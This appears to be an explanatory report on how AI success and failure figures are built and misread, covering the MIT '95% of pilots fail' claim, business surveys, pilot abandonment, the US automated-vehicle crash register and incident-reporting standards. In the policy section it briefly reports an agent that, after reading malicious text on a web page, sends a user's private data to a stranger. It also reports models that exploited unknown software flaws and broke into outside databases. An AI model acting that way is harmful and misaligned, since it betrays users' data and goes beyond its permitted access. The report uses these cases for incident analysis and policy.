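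Werbach asked Project NANDA to release its full data or retract the report. Raskar and Chari, the report's two MIT-based authors, did not respond to questions later sent for *How 95% escaped into the world*. Tod Machover, faculty director of the MIT Media Lab, where both work, replied that the report was preliminary and that the researchers had posted it briefly to invite feedback. In December 2025, a spokesperson for MIT's leadership described it as "unpublished, non-peer-reviewed work" in which MIT investigators had been involved.

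Those answers are fair to the researchers, who are entitled to circulate a rough draft. The commentator Maria Sukhareva noted that the report was labeled "preliminary." But the draft also carried MIT's logo, and Challapally gave interviews about its findings during the supposed feedback period.

Another criticism concerns the authors' interests. Wiblin points out that all four work on AI agents or the infrastructure for them. They concluded that business AI fails mainly because it can't learn, remember or adapt. They recommended agent systems as the remedy and named NANDA among the technologies that would make this possible. They also advised companies to buy such systems instead of building their own.

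The appendix explains what NANDA is and says the report was a collaboration with it, but the report doesn't present this as a conflict of interest. Kahn thinks NANDA might have an incentive to portray current AI methods as failing, but saw no sign that it had skewed the results. The incentive is a good reason to want the data, but it isn't evidence that the numbers are false. It is a bigger concern for the report's explanation of why projects stalled than for the 5% figure, because the explanation left a lot of room for interpretation. According to Wiblin, the report's own survey found that the leading barrier was a general unwillingness to adopt new tools, which better software might not fix.

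Some critics of the claim have overstated AI's success. Wiblin says that a quarter of custom AI applications "rapidly turn a profit", but the 25% is a share of organisations, not applications, and an organisation could count as successful without any profit. In the podcast transcript, Wiblin says that staff at over 90% of the companies regularly used generative AI. The figure in the written summary is "over 90% of staff", which is a much stronger claim. A company with 1,000 employees could count towards the first figure even if only 50 of them used a chatbot.

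*How 95% escaped into the world* has a similar problem. It calculates a 25% success rate for organisations that ran pilots, which implies 75% failure, and then calls a failure rate in the "low-80s" defensible. A few sentences later it puts the figure at around 85%, now for organisations in general. It doesn't show how to get from one number to the next. The report's data are too thin to support a precise replacement for the 95%, so Werbach was right not to offer one. Werbach also cautioned against concluding that most deployments succeed just because the report didn't prove that most fail.

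### What defenders say it gets right

Most of the report's defenders care more about its advice than its headline. Kahn thinks its real message was that companies were using the technology badly, not that the technology didn't work. People didn't know how to use the tools or redesign their work around them. Kahn adds that earlier surveys also found high failure rates, though they defined failure differently. LeadDev's *If 95% of generative AI pilots fail, what's going wrong?* (2025) says the study may be "overblown" but uses it to remind readers of the basics of introducing new technology.

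This advice was already sensible before the report, which adds little evidence for it. The diagnosis also differs between accounts. Kahn describes the "learning gap" as people failing to learn how to use AI, while Wiblin describes the problem in the report as tools failing to learn from their users. Estrada includes both. A company would train its staff if it accepted Kahn's version, but buy different software if it accepted Wiblin's.

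The advice to buy tools instead of building them has some support from outside the report. *The MIT Nanda "Gen AI Divide" report is misleading*, a post by someone at an AI vendor, rejects the 95% figure but says the advantage of outside partners matches the vendor's own data. The post argues that vendors have already dealt with the unusual cases that internal teams fail to handle, such as badly formatted spreadsheets. This is plausible, though a vendor has an obvious reason to say it.

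The comparison may also be unfair to internal builds. Estrada notes that many firms in finance and other heavily regulated industries were building their own systems. If companies build their own tools mainly when the job is difficult or the data is sensitive, these projects would fail more often even if the internal teams were as good as the vendors. The report's 67% and 33% figures come from interview responses, and Challapally and colleagues warned that they aren't comprehensive market data.

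The report also claims that back-office work offered better returns than sales and marketing, where companies spent more than half of their generative AI budgets. This claim has a similar weakness, because some of the difference could come from how easily companies can measure a return. The savings from cancelling a contract with an outside agency are much easier to measure than the sales that came from an AI-written email.

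Any of these lessons may also be out of date, because the organisations were describing projects from 2024 and early 2025, which ran on much weaker models than today's.

### Did it move the stock market?

The report probably contributed to a fall in technology shares on August 19, 2025, but nobody has shown how much. According to Fortune's *Just don't call it an AI bubble* (2025), the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy US share index, fell 1.4% that day, its largest drop in three weeks. The chipmaker Nvidia lost 3.5% and the software company Palantir lost 9.4%. Nolan (2025) reports in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of 'bubble' in AI* that shares also fell in Asia, where the Japanese technology investor SoftBank lost more than 7%.

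The timing fits, since Estrada's article had come out the previous morning. But technology shares were already expensive, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned late the week before that investors were overexcited about AI. Nolan wrote only that the report seemed to have sparked the sell-off "in part". The bank UBS was similarly cautious in a note to investors, *What tech pressure says about the AI trade*. It added that nearly 70% of the companies in the S&P 500, a broader index of large US companies, rose that day, so investors were moving out of technology shares rather than panicking generally.

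The damage to share prices was also modest. By the end of August, the Nasdaq 100, which tracks the largest companies on the exchange, was down 0.16% for the month, according to Fortune's *Tech stocks head south as investors see that growth in AI may not be limitless* (2025).

Kahn thinks the reaction had more to do with nervous investors looking for reasons to sell than with AI itself. Earlier surveys with comparable failure rates had not hurt the market, and Altman's warning was about privately held start-ups, not the public companies whose shares fell. The report gave investors a simple number with MIT's name attached, though few of them could have read it.

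## Why other business surveys disagree about AI's success rate

Recent surveys put the share of companies that benefit from AI at anywhere from about 11% to 74%. The highest figure is based on managers' impressions of the return on their company's spending, and the lowest on executives' answers about sales per employee. None of these surveys directly tests the claim that 95% of pilots fail, because they define success differently and mostly count companies rather than pilots.

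### Six studies and their tests

*Accountable Acceleration* (Korst and Puntoni, 2025) surveyed 801 senior decision-makers at large US companies for the Wharton business school. It asked what return their company's generative AI initiatives had brought so far, "based on internal conversations with colleagues and senior leadership". In total, 74% reported a positive return, with 39% choosing moderately positive and 35% significantly positive. A significantly positive return could mean either clear financial gains or major operational improvements, so a company could report one without making any money from AI.

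The consultancy McKinsey asked about profit more directly. In *The state of AI in 2025*, Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) found that 39% of respondents attributed at least some of their company's earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT) to AI. Many of the other 61% may not have known whether AI had an effect, since the survey covered people at all levels. On a related question about profitability, 36% reported an improvement, 36% no effect and 2% a decline, while 26% didn't know. About half of those who gave an opinion said AI had improved profitability.

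A year later, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that almost the same share, 37%, reported an effect on EBIT.

For *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025), the market research company S&P Global asked 1,006 managers and other professionals what percentage of AI proofs of concept (early trials, much like pilots) their organisation abandoned before production.

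*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the most pessimistic result. Three central banks and an Australian university asked chief executives, finance chiefs and senior finance managers in four countries the same questions, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*. Of those surveyed, 89% reported no effect on labour productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the past three years, as quoted in NDTV's *Over 90% Of Companies Admit AI Has Done Nothing For Employment*.

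The table also includes Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026), in *The Enterprise AI Playbook*, a Stanford study that looked only at successful projects.

| Study | Who answered | Unit | What counted as success | Period | Measured or judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korst and Puntoni | 801 senior decision-makers at large US companies | Company | A positive return, including operational gains | To date (mid-2025) | Judged | 74% positive |
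| Singla and colleagues | 1,993 people at all levels | Company | Any effect on EBIT | Not specified | Judged | 39% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people at all levels | Company | Any effect on EBIT | Not specified | Judged | 37% |
| S&P Global | 1,006 mid-level and senior staff, North America and Europe | Company, asked about its projects | Project not abandoned before production | Not specified (late 2024 survey) | Judged | 42% of companies abandoned most projects |
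| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries | Company | A change in sales per employee | Past three years | Judged | 89% no effect |
| Pereira and colleagues | Executives and project leaders at 41 organisations | Project | In regular use, with measured value | At least three months | Company's own figures | 51 successes, no success rate |

Sales per employee is a demanding test. If AI lets staff finish an hour early but the company sells no more and employs the same number of people, this measure shows no change in productivity. Small gains could also easily be missed among ordinary changes in sales. Yotzov and colleagues report that the same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which is less than half a percent a year.

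The 89% may also include companies that don't use AI, which would repeat the problem with the 95% figure. Only 69% of the surveyed businesses used it. If the 89% covers every business and only users could see an effect, then 11 of every 69 users saw one, or 16%. That is still far below Wharton's 74%, so including non-users would explain only a little of the gap.

### What the 42% counts

S&P Global's 42% is the share of companies that abandoned most of their AI projects before production, up from 17% a year earlier. The separate figure for the share of projects abandoned is 46%, the average of the percentages that respondents gave for their own companies.

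The news site CIO Dive distinguished the share of companies from the share of projects, but others confused them. The headline of This Week Health's *AI Project Failures Surge to 42% as Companies Struggle to Scale* presented a share of companies as a project failure rate. The article then described the figure as the share of companies "expected to abandon their AI initiatives in 2025". The software company Anaconda wrote that the average organisation abandoned 46% of its proofs of concept, "up from 17% in 2024", although the 17% was a share of companies.

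Reports often give the wrong year too. *'AI fatigue' is settling in as companies' proofs of concept increasingly fail* (Lazzaro, 2025) reported in June 2025 that the share had reached 42% "so far this year". But S&P Global did the survey in October and November 2024, and *Generative AI experiences rapid adoption, but with mixed outcomes* (Johnston, 2025) had published the result by January 13. The figure therefore doesn't cover projects that companies stopped in 2025.

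Three invented companies show how much the unit matters:

| Company | Pilots | Abandoned | Share abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| B | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| C | 5 | 4 | 80% |

Two of the three companies (67%) abandoned most of their pilots. The average company abandoned 53% of its pilots. But together, the companies abandoned only 30 of their 115 pilots (26%). All three percentages are correct, and a journalist could call any of them "the AI failure rate". Answers to S&P Global's question can produce the first two kinds of figure but not the third, because they don't include how many projects each company had.

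The rise from 17% to 42% may also exaggerate the change in how often companies abandon projects. Suppose a quarter of companies went from abandoning 50% of their projects to abandoning 60%, and the rest stayed the same. The share of companies abandoning "most" of their projects would rise by 25 percentage points, the same rise S&P Global found, while the average abandonment rate would rise by only 2.5 points. The real change was probably larger, but it's impossible to tell how much larger from the 42% alone.

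S&P Global attributes the rise to the rush into generative AI. That's plausible, but the survey question was about AI projects in general, including older kinds of machine learning.

The same survey could have supported a favourable headline, since 76% of the organisations using generative AI reported a positive effect on their revenue growth objectives, down from 81% a year earlier. But 46% had seen no "strong positive impact" on any of seven objectives. This figure is unrelated to the 46% for abandoned projects.

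Older figures are also hard to compare. The consultancy Capgemini is often credited with a 2023 finding that 88% of AI pilots never reached production. Pereira and colleagues cite an estimate from another consultancy, Accenture, that 80% to 85% of companies are stuck running experiments with low returns. The first figure is a share of pilots, while the second is a share of companies. The drop from 88% to S&P Global's 46% isn't good evidence of progress either, since a different sample or question could explain all of it.

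### One company with ten pilots

A hypothetical US insurer has 2,000 employees and $50 million in annual EBIT. It runs ten AI pilots costing $100,000 each and stops six before production. Of the four tools still in use, one saves $700,000 a year on outside contractors, one saves staff time without changing sales or headcount, and two roughly cover their running costs.

| Test | The insurer's result | Verdict |
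|---|---|---|
| Positive return so far (Korst and Puntoni) | A vice-president calls it "moderately positive" | Success |
| Any effect on EBIT (Singla and colleagues) | $700,000 a year, or 1.4% of EBIT | Success |
| At least 5% of EBIT and "significant" value (McKinsey's "high performers") | 1.4% | Failure |
| Did not abandon most projects (S&P Global) | Abandoned 60% | Failure |
| Change in sales per employee (Yotzov and colleagues) | None | Failure |
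| A project in regular use, with measured value (Pereira and colleagues) | The contractor tool qualifies | Success |

The answers also depend on when the survey is taken and who fills it in. After one year the insurer has spent $1 million and saved $700,000, so it won't break even until about month 17. A cautious manager could tell Wharton that it's too early to say. The vice-president could still truthfully choose "moderately positive", because operational improvements count. A claims handler who had never seen the accounts might tell McKinsey "don't know", and the insurer would then be counted in the 61% that supposedly saw no effect.

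A company can do better on S&P Global's test by wasting more money. If the insurer had kept one more useless pilot going until it reached production, it would have abandoned only half of its projects and would no longer be among the 42%.

### Executives judging their own spending

In the Wharton survey, senior respondents were more positive about returns than middle managers. Of those at vice-president level or above, 81% reported a positive return, compared with 69% of middle managers. The gap was wider for "significantly positive" returns (45% versus 27%). Middle managers were twice as likely to say it was too early to tell.

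Korst and Puntoni describe the middle managers as "more realistic", and they may be right. People who approved a budget have a reason to believe it paid off, and middle managers probably see more of the daily problems. But senior executives see more of the company's accounts, so they could know about gains that middle managers don't. The survey doesn't show which group is closer to the truth, because neither group's answers were checked against financial records.

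Many of the positive answers can't have been based on tracked profits. Korst and Puntoni report that 72% of respondents formally measure returns, but the measures include clicks and hours of use, which show only that people opened the software. Of the 748 respondents whose organisations measured returns in some way, 46%, or about 344, said they tracked profits or losses from generative AI. About 593 respondents reported a positive return, so at least 249 of them, or 31% of the whole sample, were at organisations that didn't track AI's effect on profit.

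*Wait, Are 74% Of Businesses Actually Seeing An ROI From Generative AI?* (2025), a post quoting the newsletter Big Technology, wrongly describes the 74% as a share of businesses that measure their returns, when it is a share of all respondents. This error makes the result sound more reliable. The post also quotes Puntoni as saying that the definition behind the 95% figure was "much more stringent" than Wharton's.

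But self-interest can't explain most of the disagreement. Yotzov and colleagues also surveyed senior executives, who had just as much reason to defend their spending, and nine in ten reported no effect on productivity. The difference probably has more to do with the questions asked. It is much easier to say yes to "Has this been worthwhile?" than to "Has this changed sales per employee?"

McKinsey's 2026 survey shows the same thing within one set of respondents. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 80% of those who used AI at work said it had improved their own productivity, 37% of respondents reported an effect on company earnings, and about 6% were "high performers". Reporters could therefore emphasize different results. ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains* says in its headline that AI is "finally paying off", even though the share reporting an effect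 on earnings hadn't grown. Enterprise DNA's *McKinsey*, from a vendor's website, says "Only 6% See Real Returns". That wording excludes every gain below 5% of EBIT, including the invented insurer's $700,000 a year.

A small change in McKinsey's questions also seems to have changed the results. The 2025 survey asked about individual uses of AI and combined the answers for each business function, such as software engineering, while the 2026 survey asked about the function as a whole. The highest share of respondents reporting that AI had cut costs in any one function fell from 56% in 2025 to 41% in 2026. A single successful tool is easier to notice than a saving across a department, so the drop isn't good evidence that AI had become less useful. Tinkoff and colleagues disclose the change in a note beneath the chart, where many readers will miss it.

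### What official surveys measure

US government surveys could avoid some of these problems, but they mostly measure whether companies use AI, not whether it works. Even estimates of use vary widely. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared a Census Bureau survey in which 18% of firms used AI with an Atlanta Fed survey that put the figure at 78%.

Part of the gap comes from weighting. The 18% figure counts every firm equally, while the 78% figure weights firms by number of employees, which gives a higher result because large firms use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that weighting the Census results by employment raises them from 18% to 32%. That accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points between the two surveys. The rest must come from other differences, such as the questions and the samples.

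Weighting would affect success rates too. In the Wharton survey, 57% of respondents at companies with at least $2 billion in revenue reported a positive return, compared with 80% at companies with $250 million to $2 billion. A quarter of those at the largest companies said it was too early to tell. If Korst and Puntoni had weighted their answers by employment, as the Atlanta Fed does, the survey's overall figure of 74% would probably have been lower.

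Companies' stated reasons for adopting AI are a poor measure of its results. A July 2026 working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis found that the reasons early adopters gave for using AI didn't consistently match what later happened in their industries, according to the news site TechInformed.

### Studies that start from success

Pereira and colleagues studied 51 projects in detail to avoid relying on vague impressions. To be included, a project had to have been in regular use for at least three months, show a measurable benefit and be suitable for wider use. The researchers interviewed people at each company and asked for internal documents.

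This method is useful for learning how a successful project works, but it can't show how common success is. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge this and don't give a success rate. The 51 cases are not evidence that AI projects usually succeed, because they were chosen for having succeeded.

The same problem affects the study's lessons, where it is easier to overlook. Pereira and colleagues write that the difference between good and bad outcomes "was never the AI model" but always the organisation, and they cite active support from senior executives as one factor. Suppose 45 of the 51 successful projects (88%) had a committed executive behind them. That would look like strong evidence for executive support, unless the same share of failed projects had one too. The researchers did ask about earlier failures, which helps, but only at companies that later succeeded. A company that tried AI with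 a weak model and gave up would not have been in the study.

McKinsey's advice has a related weakness. Tinkoff and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters of high performers had fundamentally redesigned their work around AI, compared with a quarter of other respondents. The redesign may have caused the higher profits, or companies that were already making money from AI may have had more reason to redesign their work. A single survey isn't enough to determine which explanation is right, and McKinsey has an interest in the first because it sells redesigns.

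The Stanford cases were all chosen because they succeeded, but they still contain some evidence about failure. Pereira and colleagues report that 61% of the projects, or about 31 of the 51, followed at least one failed attempt. If no two projects shared a failed attempt, there were at least 31 failures alongside the 51 successes, so at least 38% of the attempts failed.

### Is a stopped pilot a failure?

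Companies run pilots to find out whether an idea works, so a high abandonment rate can be a sign of good management. In *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies*, Romero (2025) argues that nobody expects an early experiment to make a measurable profit, and that time saved or errors avoided would be better tests.

The invented insurer shows why this argument is persuasive. All of its profit came from the contractor tool. If it had stopped all nine other pilots instead of six, its abandonment rate would have been 90%, but its profit would have been the same. The financial result depends on whether the successful pilots earn enough to pay for the unsuccessful ones.

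But Romero's argument can go too far. If every stopped pilot counts as a useful lesson, no pilot can fail. Some pilots also cost far too much to be called experiments. Sneider (2026) cites a median cost of $4.2 million, over 11 months, for an abandoned AI project, based on figures from the consultancy Pertama Partners. A company that stopped in the third month could have learned the same lesson for much less.

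The reason for stopping a project also matters. A fifth of S&P Global's respondents said a shortage of cybersecurity skills had caused a project to fail or be cancelled. Some of those projects might have succeeded with the right staff, so stopping them is little evidence of whether the technology works. S&P Global's question about abandonment doesn't separate these projects from ideas that a company tested properly and rejected, or from projects it dropped to focus on better ones.

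Companies can also stop too few pilots. The podcast episode *Agentic AI Use Cases* (Hanselman and Johnston, 2026) features S&P Global's analysts discussing the next edition of their survey. The episode's summary describes a "clogged project pipeline" in which many initiatives remain in limited deployment, although respondents think most projects deliver value. A company that never ends a pilot has an abandonment rate of zero, which would look excellent in the 2025 report, but the company could be wasting a lot of money on those pilots.

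### How often do ordinary IT projects fail?

Whether an AI failure rate of 46% is alarming or reassuring depends on how often companies abandon their other software projects. The available comparisons conflict on whether AI does better or worse than ordinary IT.

Sneider cites an estimate from the research organisation RAND that about 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other IT projects. That would mean about 40% of other IT projects fail. The AI company Brainpool, by contrast, cites a finding by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that about 47% of AI pilots reach production, compared with about 25% for traditional software sold as an online service. By that measure, about 75% of traditional software pilots fail, and AI does considerably better.

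Both comparisons could be accurate, because they probably cover different things. Trying out a vendor's finished product costs little, and a company may test four products in order to buy one. Building a system in-house is a much larger commitment, so companies are likely to abandon fewer of those projects. A project can also reach production and still disappoint, which would count as a failure under a broad definition but as a success by Menlo Ventures' measure. Menlo Ventures also invests in software companies, which gives it a reason to publicise figures showing that AI sells well.

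These baselines are too weak to show that AI projects fail unusually often or unusually rarely. A better comparison would come from asking the same companies about their AI projects and their other software projects, using the same definition of failure and time limit. S&P Global could do this by adding one question to its yearly survey.

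## How policy uses these figures and how they could be improved

Published failure figures can usually show that AI is doing some harm, but they seldom show whether it is becoming more dangerous or which rule would help. The US register of automated-vehicle crashes is more useful than most sources because analysts can turn some of its counts into rates. But a rule change in 2025 made earlier and later counts harder to compare, and only the robotaxi company Waymo publishes enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate a rate.

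### Four uses in policy debates

MIT reports that the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation's 2026 *World Disasters Report* used output from MIT's AI Incident Tracker to describe incident trends. That output can support, for example, the claim that the press is reporting more deepfake fraud. It is weak evidence for claims about the places where disaster agencies do much of their work, because the AI Incident Database covers those places poorly. It is even weaker evidence for ranking harms by severity, because MIT's two expert raters often disagreed.

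The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* cites individual cases in which models exploited unknown software flaws and broke into outside databases as evidence that once-hypothetical risks are now real. A few documented cases are enough to support that claim. The report also predicts that such incidents will become more frequent as AI improves. No reliable count of incidents exists, but the forecast depends on the trend in capabilities instead.

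Crash rates are also used in policy debates. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers. GHSA, the association of US state highway safety offices, welcomed the result in *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026). Its chief executive said people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video". The 68% figure can be used to judge Waymo on ordinary streets in the four cities studied, but not automated vehicles in general. A single crash can also justify action if it exposes a defect.

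The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), where Teoh works, has used counts to argue for changing the register. IIHS (2026) told the regulator that IIHS researchers had to discard 25% of the separate incidents they examined, and that 78% of the remaining crashes were milder than those people typically report to the police. These figures support the argument well because they describe the quality of the register rather than the danger of the cars.

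Pilot failure rates seem to have had more effect on investors than on legislation. But a government that subsidises AI adoption could easily misuse them.

### What each question needs

| Policy question | Figure it needs | Figure that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Is harm happening? | Documented cases, or a minimum count | A count that includes warnings and predictions |
| Is harm growing? | Counts under one definition with steady reporting, or repeated surveys | OECD monitor totals from before and after a change of method |
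| Is AI becoming more dangerous per use? | Harm divided by exposure | The 55% rise in the AI Incident Database |
| Which rule would help? | Causes, and results with and without the rule | A total for each type of harm |
| Is public money for adoption well spent? | Results of funded projects compared with similar unfunded ones | The 95% pilot failure rate |

A regulator needs to know why incidents happen in order to choose a rule. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses an agent that reads malicious text on a web page and then sends a user's private information to a stranger. The developer could filter what the agent reads or block websites known to be malicious. To find out which fix would have worked, an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools it used. Public databases seldom contain any of this,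 partly because it can be sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep this information and give it to investigators on request.

Judging a subsidy requires a comparison group. Suppose a government spends $10 million helping 100 companies adopt AI, and 60 of them succeed. The programme appears to have spent about $167,000 per success. But if 50 of every 100 similar companies succeed without help, it produced only ten extra successes, at $1 million each. The 40% failure rate would be accurate, but it would be almost useless for deciding whether to renew the programme.

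### The crash register and its threshold

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required certain companies to report automated-vehicle crashes since 2021. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since June 16, 2025, defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, any damage, injury or death. A car can be "involved" without touching anything if its braking or steering allegedly contributed to someone else's collision. The order covers only crashes on public roads in which the automated system was engaged at some point from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash was over.

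Companies have five days to report a crash if any of these things happened:

- Someone died or went to hospital.
- A vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.
- An airbag deployed.
- A vehicle needed towing.

They report other crashes monthly, but only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the automated vehicle was the only one involved, or it struck another vehicle or object.

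NHTSA's old reporting rules had no minimum for damage. Now, for example, a company no longer has to report a crash in which another driver bumps its automated car and does less than $1,000 of damage, with no other serious consequence, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the agency wanted to filter out many cases in which someone hit a stationary automated vehicle, because minor "fender bender" reports were less likely to help its investigations.

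The amendment also ended most double reporting, in which two companies filed reports on the same crash. Crashes involving driver-assistance systems, which need an attentive human driver, no longer have to be reported just because a vehicle was towed. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports criticised that change and said the government should strengthen the programme instead.

### What happened to the count

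The crash count rose despite the higher threshold. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, combined the files from before and after the amendment and reduced 3,773 filings to 2,450 separate crashes. Of these, 828 happened by the end of 2024 and 1,622 from January 2025 to August 2026, so the monthly average rose from about 20 to about 81. Much of the growth probably comes from more driving, since Mengesha and colleagues estimate that automated vehicles' mileage more than tripled between 2024 and 2025.

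Did the crashes become more serious? Jang's totals for each period give three different answers, depending on the definition:

| What counts as a serious crash | 2021–2024 | 2025–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least a minor injury, an airbag deployment or any tow | 243 (29%) | 809 (50%) |
| At least a minor injury or an airbag deployment | 103 (12%) | 216 (13%) |
| A reasonable person would report it to the police | 230 (28%) | 245 (15%) |

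Tows account for almost all of the large apparent rise in crash severity under the first definition. Companies often tow an automated car that can't continue by itself, even when the damage is slight. Over the whole period, Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow and 159 in which the other party's vehicle did.

The fall in the last row is also doubtful. It comes from running a language model on the companies' own descriptions, and Jang found that these descriptions often omit an injury or a police visit recorded elsewhere in the same report. The second row is probably the best guide, and it barely changed.

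The amendment also makes it harder to interpret Mengesha and colleagues' finding that crashes per mile fell by over 40% in 2025. The threshold rose halfway through that year, which they don't mention. To explain the whole fall, the new rules would have had to remove about 740 crashes from the 2025 count.

Jang's figures suggest that the rules removed far fewer crashes. Most crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment remained reportable, and such crashes made up 12.4% of the total before 2025. If that share had stayed the same under the old rules, the 216 later cases would imply about 1,740 crashes, only 7% more than the 1,622 recorded. This estimate is rough because the mix of crashes may have changed. It still suggests that the rate fell, though probably by somewhat less than Mengesha and colleagues calculated.

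### How mileage turns crashes into rates

Comparing rates can mislead as badly as comparing counts if the rates use different reporting thresholds. Jang's data contain 455 crashes of Waymo's driverless cars from 2021 to 2024, or about 9.1 per million miles over the company's roughly 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same cities had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, according to the news site Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's rate is more than twice as high, but it includes scratches that Waymo had to report and that few human drivers would tell the police about.

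Teoh and colleagues made the reporting thresholds more alike. They reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, then to 736 crashes on public roads with the automation in use. They read each crash description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on it. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, or 22%. Of these, 64 involved Waymo's driverless cars, a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate.

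This method depends on judgement, but the result doesn't seem very sensitive to it. When Jang applied a similar test using a language model, about 27% of a comparable set of crashes qualified instead of 22%. If Waymo's driverless crashes increased in the same proportion, its rate would be about 1.6 per million miles, still roughly 60% below the human rate. The result varies more by location. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample there was small.

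Cruise, Zoox and other companies accounted for 70 of the 159 police-reportable crashes, but their crash rates are unknown because they don't publish their mileage. A search for "driverless" crashes can also leave these companies out by accident, because Waymo entered "none" under driver type for its driverless cars, while Cruise entered "remote". Jang found that searching only for "none" would return 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's.

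The new threshold also starts a new series. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026, over an estimated 116 million driverless miles. That is about 5.6 crashes per million miles, compared with 9.1 before 2025. Some of this 39% drop comes from the rule change, though Waymo could advertise all of it as an improvement. The 648 crashes may also include some with a human supervisor in the car, which would make the new rate too high.

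### Should companies have to publish exposure?

IIHS wants NHTSA to require monthly mileage reports by location, keep one record per crash, and mark which reporting rule each crash met. NHTSA declined to add mileage in May 2026. It described the register as an early-warning system for defects, not a tool for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and said it could ask for mileage during an investigation. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) also distinguishes monitoring incidents from comparing safety.

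NHTSA is right that it doesn't need a rate to spot a defect. If a car drags a pedestrian along the road, the agency should investigate regardless of how many miles the fleet has driven. Its staff are also careful about what they infer from the register. Espeland (2026), of NHTSA, presented an analysis of 1,493 crashes with a note that it contained no safety claims.

But NHTSA's other objection, the burden on companies, is weak for robotaxi fleets, whose operators almost certainly track mileage already. NHTSA estimates that companies spend 19,208 hours a year on the register. If each of the 67 automated-vehicle companies it expects to report also filed its mileage every month, at the two hours NHTSA allows for a crash report, they would spend about 1,600 more hours a year, an increase of 8%.

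Mileage would be much harder to collect for driver-assistance systems in private cars. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that manufacturers may not hear about a crash unless the owner contacts them. A company with better data connections to its cars can report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them.

The lack of mileage data will soon matter more. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable automated-vehicle crashes a year, over five times the 1,021 that Mengesha and colleagues counted for 2025. Headlines about a surge in crashes are almost certain, whether or not the cars become safer. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would be a good opportunity to add mileage to the reporting requirements.

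A legal requirement would also be more dependable than voluntary disclosure. Waymo (2025) stopped showing police-reported crash results on its safety website, though people can still download them. It explained that California's police data miss many crashes that only damage property. That is sensible, but the company still decides which comparisons most visitors see.

Chatbot companies could publish usage figures, such as the number of conversations about health. Companies that consider their totals commercially sensitive could publish only the growth, for example that these conversations rose 2.3-fold in a year. That would be enough to estimate whether harm was growing faster than use, provided the share of harm that gets reported stayed about the same.

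### One definition or several?

In 2025, the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, which it intends as a global benchmark. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the framework uses the OECD's existing definition, which requires actual harm. Dixon and Frase (2025), in work for CSET, proposed standard components for mandatory reports, covering the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the surrounding context. Their proposal also builds on the OECD's definition, but it counts near misses as incidents. If one country adopted the OECD framework and another adopted Dixon and Frase's proposal, both could cite the OECD and still publish totals that aren't comparable.

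The main argument for a shared definition is that governments could compare and combine their figures, and companies wouldn't have to assess the same event under several sets of rules. IIHS values the crash register partly because it avoids "needless" differences between states, and NHTSA also wants to replace the differing state rules. Mengesha and colleagues point out a related problem within a single EU law, the AI Act, under which reports go to different authorities with no requirement to combine or publish them.

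The case against a single definition is that definitions serve different legal purposes. An emergency office needs to hear quickly about a few grave events, while a researcher wants many small ones, including unproven allegations. A company that breaks NHTSA's order can face fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, so it has to be able to tell what it must report. A broad definition can help with this, because "any physical impact" takes much less judgement to apply than SB 53's "materially increased catastrophic risk".

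Governments could keep separate legal thresholds and still get most of the benefits of a common definition by requiring the same information in each report. Suppose companies in one country report 100 events, of which 60 are near misses, 37 involve lesser harm and three involve serious harm. Dixon and Frase would count 100 incidents, the OECD would count 40, and a regulator interested only in serious incidents would count three. If each report records whether harm happened and how severe it was, anyone can calculate all three totals. If companies report only the three serious cases, nobody can calculate the other two totals.

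The drawback is that someone has to collect all 100. NHTSA narrowed its register to avoid this kind of work, and IIHS suggests a shorter form for minor crashes as a compromise. Shared fields seem more realistic than a single definition, and they let researchers apply several taxonomies to the same incidents.

### What people who use the figures want

From January to April 2026, Mengesha and colleagues consulted 42 AI risk and safety professionals, 31 by video and 11 in writing. They also surveyed 44 people, 29 of whom had taken part in the consultations. The survey respondents included nine each from academia, consulting and financial services, seven from civil society, five from non-governmental AI research and testing, four from government and one from a technology company.

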